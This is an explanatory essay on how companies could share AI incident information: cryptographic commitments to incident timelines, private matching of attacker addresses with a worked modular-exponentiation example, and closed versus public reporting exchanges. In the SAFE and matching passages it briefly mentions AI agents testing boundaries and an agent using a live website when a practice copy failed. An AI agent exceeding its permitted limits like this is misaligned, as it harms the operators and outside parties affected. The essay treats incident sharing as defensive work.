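A company can use a cryptographic commitment to prove what it knew on a certain date without revealing it at the time. The company adds a long random number to its report, calculates a hash of the whole text and publishes only the hash. Months later, it releases the report and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If a single character has changed, the hashes won't match. Without the random number, a reader could guess a short text such as "version 4.2.0.1" and hash it to check the guess.

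Anthropic has used commitments for unfixed software flaws that its AI models found. It published a hash of each flaw's details. Attackers learn nothing from the hash, and once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the details and show that it had them when it published the hash.

The method could also make accounts of AI incidents more trustworthy. If OpenAI had committed to its internal timeline on July 21, readers of its August report could have checked that nobody had changed the detection dates in between. But a commitment can't show that the original text was true, and readers can't force a company to release that text. A company might also commit to several accounts and later reveal the most flattering one. An intermediary could prevent this by accepting only one commitment for each incident.

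Until the release, the reader has nothing to act on, which makes a commitment almost worthless for sharing an attacker's address.

### Matching without showing the data

Private matching lets two companies find out whether the same attacker visited both of them without showing each other their logs. Each company uses a secret number, because exchanging plain hashes of the internet addresses would not keep the logs private. A computer can hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and see which ones match.

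In one version, both companies agree on a large prime and use the same rule to turn each address into a number. Company A raises its numbers to a secret power and sends B only the remainders after division by the prime. B raises those remainders to its own secret power and again keeps only the remainders after division. They then repeat the process with B's addresses, with B going first. The order of the two powers doesn't affect the result, so an address in both logs produces the same final number.

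Take 23 as the prime, and suppose that an address in both logs becomes 4. A's secret power is 3 and B's is 5.

- A calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. B calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3.
- B calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. A calculates 12³, which also leaves 3.

Both results are 3, so the address matches. If B also had an address that became 9, that address would end up as 6 and match nothing in A's log. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to reverse a step like the one from 4 to 18.

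Private matching can show that two companies have the same problem, or that two reports in a database describe the same event, but it can't explain the problem. It also requires exact matches, so it would miss a malicious prompt with one word changed. A dishonest company could also enter addresses it had never seen to learn whether they were in the other company's log.

*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who points out that agents' failures are often behavioral, with no signature to look for and no patch to install. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes a case in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it.

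Two companies could try matching their incidents using an agreed list of failures, such as "used a live website when the practice copy failed". But if the list had only 200 entries, either company could enter all 200 and learn every failure the other had recorded.

### Closed circles and the people outside them

Accascina's main worry about SAFE is that outsiders will "keep making mistakes the members already understand". People build AI systems wherever they can get a model and enough computing power, and most of them will never join an exchange. Their failures can also harm the members. The founder of the AI Incident Database created it for a similar reason, after seeing companies repeat one another's mistakes because they had no shared way to learn from them.

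The usual objection to letting outsiders read the reports is that companies would stop reporting. In Chi's survey, people who exchange threat information strongly preferred private channels, which supports this objection. AI companies may be even warier because they would be reporting on their own products.

In the booking agent case, if 100 companies in a closed exchange receive the full report, together they gain $800,000. If 10,000 companies use AI agents and all of them can read the vaguer version, together they gain $40 million. The closed exchange would do more good only if publishing discouraged more than 49 out of every 50 reports.

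The exchange can give members the full report and publish a less detailed version. Wei and Heim treat who receives reports as separate from what happens after reporting. Accascina proposes a similar division, in which reports stay confidential and the lessons are public unless there is a specific reason to withhold them. Any exception should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not have the final say on whether publication was safe.

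NASA has worked this way for decades without running short of reports. But AI developers are easier to identify than pilots, so even publishing a lesson might discourage some of them from reporting. The number is unknown because neither MITRE nor the Frontier Model Forum gives a count of reports in the documents describing its exchange, and SAFE had not begun collecting reports.

The harm from secrecy also depends on the kind of lesson. A problem in training the largest models concerns few companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, so a closed discussion may reach nearly everyone who can use the lesson. A problem with shared memory in a booking agent could affect any small software company with a few dental clinics as customers, and such a company is unlikely to belong to any exchange.
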